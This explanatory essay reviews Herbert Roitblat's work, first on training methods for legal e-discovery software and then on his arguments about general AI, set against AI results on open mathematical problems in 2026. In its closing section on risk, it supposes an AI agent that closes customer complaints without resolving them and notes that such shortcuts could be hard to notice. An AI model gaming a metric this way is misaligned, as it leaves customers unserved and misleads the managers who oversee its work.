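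Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, made their own comparison using emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For a government-sponsored research exercise in 2009, teams had searched 836,165 emails and attachments for documents that met mock legal requests. A senior attorney ruled on disputed documents, which provided a better standard than the Verizon study had. On five requests, searches that combined software with human judgment had an average precision of 84.7%, compared with 31.7% for law students and professional reviewers. Average recall was 76.7% compared with 59.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The software-assisted searches required people to read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

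Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged that 65% were plainly responsive rather than close calls. One request was for documents about the destruction of evidence, and a reviewer had rejected an email whose writer said he would be "shredding" until 11 that morning.

This is stronger evidence that software can help people outperform a full manual review than the Verizon study provides. It is weaker evidence about the typical product, because Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams, out of eleven, that seemed most likely to beat manual review. Cormack had worked on one of them. The other, from the company H5, wrote many precise search queries and did not use machine learning.

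### The dispute over training documents

Roitblat agreed with Grossman and Cormack that software could do the job, but disagreed with them about how to train it. In a post for OrcaTec (2013), he wrote that the training examples must be labeled correctly, judged by the same standard throughout, and representative of the whole collection. A random sample is representative, whereas documents that a lawyer finds with keywords may all resemble what the lawyer already had in mind. Training on random samples is usually called passive learning, while in active learning the software helps to choose the examples. Roitblat argued that passive learning has advantages.

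In 2014, Cormack and Grossman tested the two approaches in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. They used four of the Enron requests and four real legal matters, and simulated a human reviewer using existing human labels. The active version began with 1,000 documents from a keyword search. The software learned from those and picked the 1,000 remaining documents most likely to be responsive. The simulated reviewer labeled them, and the cycle repeated. In the passive version, the software trained only on random documents and then ranked the rest for review. The table shows how many documents the reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to reach 75% recall.

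| Task | Share of documents that were responsive | Active learning | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron: financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Enron: prepaid transactions | 0.34% | 6,000 | 56,000 |
| Regulatory request A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 85,000 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Enron: football | 1.22% | 11,000 | 35,000 |
| Enron: an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11,000 | 26,000 |
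| Regulatory request B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Regulatory request D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Active learning needed less reading on all eight tasks, even though random training was scored as if the lawyers had guessed the best size for the training sample. The gap was widest on the three tasks where responsive documents were rarest. When only 0.25% of documents are responsive, a random sample of 1,000 contains two or three, which gives the software very little to learn from. In the Verizon sample, where 9.8% were responsive, 1,000 random documents would contain about 98. Cormack and Grossman had no collections that rich to test, but they expected active learning to keep a smaller lead there.

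They also answered the worry about unrepresentative examples. Random samples represent common kinds of document well but can miss rare ones. If a collection held a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each responsive, a random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten responsive emails but perhaps no responsive spreadsheets. The software might then treat spreadsheets as irrelevant.

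*Random vs active selection*, a commentary republished by ComplexDiscovery, objected that the paper partly mixed up how to choose the first examples with how to choose the later ones. The paper's additional tests help to separate the two questions. Active learning that began with a random sample did about as well as before on seven tasks, but it failed badly on the forecasts task, where the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. The results therefore depended mostly on the choice of later examples.

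The experiment did not test OrcaTec's product. Cormack and Grossman mainly used a learning method called a support vector machine, which Roitblat had said OrcaTec did not use. They got the same ranking of approaches with two other methods, so a different result for OrcaTec would be surprising, but only a direct test could confirm or rule that out.

Grossman and Cormack had compared eDiscovery to roasting a turkey, and argued that lawyers using a scientifically tested method do not always need to measure how well it worked. Roitblat replied in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey* that a method that worked well in the laboratory may not work as well in a real case, just as a turkey may not taste as good from your own kitchen. He also argued that they had exaggerated the burden of checking. He had a good point about measurement, but it doesn't support training the software on randomly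 chosen examples. Lawyers can train it on whatever examples work best and then use a separate random sample to check the result.

The exchange became bitter. In *Talking Turkey*, Cormack and Grossman accused their critics of spreading "disinformation" through social media and mailings instead of publishing in scientific journals. In *After the eDiscovery Turkey*, Roitblat admitted that OrcaTec's home page had credited Cormack and Grossman with a sentence they never wrote, and he removed it. He maintained that they had not addressed his main questions.

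Roitblat published some results from real cases. On the OrcaTec blog, he reported that about 81% of the documents predictive coding had recommended in a Virginia lawsuit, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, were responsive. In another matter, a professional team reviewed documents selected by keyword, and the lead attorneys accepted only 30% of those the team had marked as responsive. The two cases involved different documents and different judges of what was responsive, so the gap may not come from the software. Both figures also measure precision, which a reviewer can raise by being more reluctant to mark documents as responsive, as Roitblat had explained with his hearing test.

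## What did he go on to argue about general AI, and does it hold up?

In *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, published by MIT Press in October 2020, Roitblat argues that AI systems have only ever solved what he calls path problems. In a path problem, the solver starts with a description of the situation, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and has to find a series of moves that reaches the goal. Chess is an example. Training a neural network is another, because each small change to the connection strengths is a move and a low error is the goal.

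People notice for themselves that something is wrong, decide what the problem is and find a useful way to represent it. Roitblat argues that a general intelligence would have to do the same, and that nobody has found a method for this.

One objection is that deep neural networks learn their own representations. The technology site TechTalks quotes his answer in *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* (2021), a review of the book. People choose a network's structure, he wrote, and that structure determines which representations it can form. That is true, but a large network can form an enormous number of representations, and training determines which ones it does form. He also told the site that language models such as GPT-3 were "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction." He expected larger networks to become better at path problems without getting closer to general intelligence.

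### What a machine would need in order to understand

In the 2024 essay, Roitblat argued that language models lack the concepts people connect words to when they understand a sentence. He thinks these concepts work like small, fallible theories. For example, a child who gets cotton candy on her first trip to the zoo will expect it on the next one. A language model, as he describes it, learns only which words tend to appear near which others. If it had seen just two sentences, identical except that one ended in "won" and the other in "lost," it would treat those words as near synonyms.

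He gave ChatGPT a variation on an old riddle, asking whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. It replied that they weigh the same, although a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. A Google search for the usual version, with a pound of each, gave him thousands of results, while his gave only one. He concluded that the familiar wording had controlled the answer. His explanation is reasonable, but one mistake by a 2024 chatbot can't show what later models are unable to do.

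The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer following rules for Chinese characters would never know what they mean. Roitblat calls Searle's reasoning arbitrary. He thinks a machine could understand if it had concepts of things like objects and causes that were separate from the statistics of language, but he leaves open how to build such concepts.

### Anthropogenic debt

Roitblat's best-known argument about AI concerns how much of the work people do. He made an early version of it in *Building artificial intelligence*, a July 2021 essay for TechTalks, after DeepMind researchers proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce general intelligence. He discussed their program AlphaZero, which had mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its developers had given it the rules, a network that turned a board position into a probability for each move,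 and a method for searching the tree of possible moves, though they described it as starting from a blank slate. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, or that players take turns.

In the 2025 paper, Roitblat called this human contribution "anthropogenic debt." He started with a formula from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos:

learning = representation + evaluation + optimization.

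People supply the representation and the measure of success, and the machine does the optimizing. For generative AI, Roitblat listed 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He listed one machine contribution, adjusting the parameters (the connection strengths and similar numbers). He compared giving the machine credit to praising a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across.

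One of his examples involves Bongard problems. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in the first group share that those in the second lack. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do a version of this. He first trained it on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. It then only had to pick which of two new drawings belonged with the first group, rather than find and state the idea that set the group apart. Roitblat therefore credits Kharagorgiev with most of the intelligence.

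He found a less obvious reliance on people in a 2024 medical study, which reported how well a language model made diagnoses on its own. The researchers had spent considerable time refining its prompt, while the doctors who used the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes. He concluded that the study had really compared good prompts with hasty ones.

These are good reasons to check who did what before crediting a machine, but they don't show that the machine's share is always small. The number of entries on each list doesn't measure how hard each part was, and "the adjustment of parameters" covers everything that a model learns. That phrase also describes only training. When someone gives a finished model a new problem, its parameters normally stay fixed while it writes out and tests possible approaches. The designers built the system, but they did not choose an approach to that problem.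 People also depend on brains they did not design and ideas that others taught them, and Roitblat does not count that against their intelligence.

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger takes the argument further in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which bases its definition of general intelligence on Roitblat's book. The definition includes reasoning, problem solving and learning, which Jaeger thinks programmers can at least partly formalize. It also includes common sense, setting one's own goals, handling ambiguity and creating new representations, which he thinks they cannot. An organism has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from someone else. Jaeger expects general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory. Roitblat is less pessimistic and thinks computers may achieve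 it after discoveries that nobody can yet predict.

### Insight problems and the mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat's second argument is that some problems can't be solved by getting gradually closer to an answer. He calls them insight problems, because the solver has to find a new way to represent them. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from the book, he asks what comes next in the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9. Arithmetic doesn't help, because the digits are in alphabetical order of their English names, so the next three are 1, 7, 6.

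His main example in 2025 was the mutilated checkerboard. An ordinary board of 64 squares can be covered by 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off.

One approach is to try arrangements until one works or none are left. The full board alone has more than 12 million arrangements, so a computer could do this but a person couldn't hope to. A person also learns almost nothing from each failure about whether the next attempt will succeed.

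The other approach is to think about the colors:

1. The full board has 32 red squares and 32 black ones.
2. Diagonally opposite corners are the same color. If both are red, cutting them off leaves 30 red squares and 32 black ones.
3. Neighboring squares always differ in color, so every domino covers one red square and one black one.
4. However they are arranged, 31 dominoes would cover 31 red squares and 31 black ones. The board doesn't have 31 red squares, so they cannot cover it.

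The argument takes a few lines and also works for a 100-by-100 board, where trying every arrangement would be impractical. It doesn't settle every such puzzle, though. If someone removes the two squares next to a corner and two squares of the other color elsewhere, the colors balance but no domino can cover the corner.

Roitblat borrowed a comparison from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which someone looking for a diamond in a dark room can feel around on the floor or look for the light switch. He wrote that an AI model could do either, but could not change from one to the other unless its designers had built in both.

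### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

In February 2025 Roitblat wrote that generative models could repeat insights people had published but could not solve "insight problems for which there is no known answer." He applied his general conclusion to "foreseeable" models as well as current ones, so it is fair to test it on the models of 2026.

The invariant subspace problem is a good test. It concerns a Hilbert space, which is like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions, and rules that move its points around without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. In ordinary space, a rotation moves most points but never moves a point off the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule on an infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep the points of some smaller space within it. (The exact question is about bounded linear operators and closed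 subspaces, and excludes the zero point and the whole space.)

In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude model had constructed a rule that leaves no such smaller space. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits computer-checked proofs, then rebuilt the formal version and reported in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that the proof passed three separate checkers and that the formal statement matches the original question. Claude had no published answer to repeat, and there is no obvious way to measure whether a half-finished construction is getting closer. Roitblat identifies insight problems by these features.

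In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with internal Claude models. His involvement makes that proof weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. The 372 results OpenAI released in October are more useful here because, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

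In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples among the models' 372 results, or 21%. If the models were only searching very quickly, most of their results might be counterexamples, since a fast searcher could stumble on those.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own methods in two of OpenAI's solutions. He is known for replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be less alike. Roitblat could point out that the method was Sauer's. He had already conceded that a model trained on every paper about tiling could probably pick out the coloring argument. But his 2024 essay quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought invention lies in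 finding an "unsuspected kinship" between known facts. Applying Sauer's method to two distant problems fits that description well. Roitblat's 2025 claim about unsolved insight problems was wrong.

### Whether choosing the problem is the hard part

Roitblat can still reply that people chose and stated these problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and Leech and colleagues note that the company published the prompts for only ten. So outsiders can't check how much help most of the prompts contained. Roitblat made the same complaint about the medical study.

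He could add that mathematics suits machines unusually well. A formal proof has a starting point, permitted steps and a definite test of success, so finding one is a path problem by his own definition. But the mutilated checkerboard also fits that definition. A solver can reach the answer by trying every arrangement or by thinking about colors, so whether the problem takes insight depends on how someone solves it. If a computer's ability to check the answers rules out the open problems of 2026, it also rules out his own example.

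The reply about who chose the problems is better, because his definition of general intelligence has always included framing them. In 2025 he wrote that a general intelligence would have to handle a problem from its inception to checking the answer. OpenAI's model did much of the later work. Unless the unpublished prompts contained hints, it found its own approach to each question. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. But people supplied the questions, which mathematicians had already stated precisely.

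Many problems don't come already stated. Roitblat's example is climate change, where someone first has to decide whether the problem is to remove carbon from the atmosphere or to emit less. Solving problems that mathematicians have already stated doesn't show that a model could make such a choice well, or find a question worth asking, so that part of his argument still holds.

### Why passing a test proves little

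Roitblat's third argument is that passing tests does not prove a machine is generally intelligent, even though a generally intelligent machine would pass many of them. He compares inferring general intelligence from test results to blaming a particular child because the cookie jar is empty. He also describes two people who passed the bar exam with the same score, one by studying law and the other by memorizing the answers without learning any law.

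He applied this argument to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Developers could generate a huge number of possible grids and pay people to label the rule behind each one. A model trained on those labels might then score well even though people had done the reasoning. Roitblat presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that anyone did it, so his argument shows that a high score has more than one possible explanation but doesn't establish which is right.

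He writes that the questions about AI are similar to those researchers investigated in the 1980s, when they tried to find out whether an animal or person had learned specific associations or was using concepts. He sees one important difference, which is that people know how AI models were built and trained. He therefore thinks that a claim of deeper processes in a model needs extraordinary evidence. But people can know how a network was trained without knowing what it learned. For example, training a network to give correct sums rewards it both for memorizing them and for finding a general method of addition.

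A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued the opposite, that general intelligence in machines had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its reasoning that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that although no single test is decisive, "evidence accumulates." In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this assumes functionalism, a theory that defines mental states by what they do, and says general intelligence is here only "if we squint."

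Roitblat is right that a score alone doesn't reveal a method. But a test can provide evidence about the method when the possible explanations predict different results, and he calls for experiments of this kind. A model that has memorized answers should do well on old questions and badly on new ones, so the 2026 results on open problems are strong evidence against memorization. Unlike a score, a proof also lets mathematicians see which ideas it uses, even if they don't know how the model found them. None of this shows that the same abilities extend to problems without a clear test of success, such as Roitblat's example of how best to protect Venice from flooding.

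### His view of the risks

Roitblat has long rejected the idea that machines will take over. "There will be no robo-apocalypse," he wrote in the article adapted from his book. In 2025 he argued that models so dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent." He expects danger from the stupidity of the machines and the credulity of their users. A doctor acting on a fluent but wrong diagnosis would be an example.

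The argument about control is flawed because a model may need people to design and train it and still behave in ways they don't want once it is running. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to close as many customer complaints as it can. People chose the model, the goal and the prompt, but the agent might still close complaints without resolving them.

Roitblat also called the models of 2025 "too basic" to pose the risks governments worry about. That claim is harder to defend for models that solve open problems in mathematics, and a more capable agent's shortcuts could be harder to notice. His warning about credulity holds up better, since a manager who looked only at the number of closed complaints would think the agent was doing excellent work.
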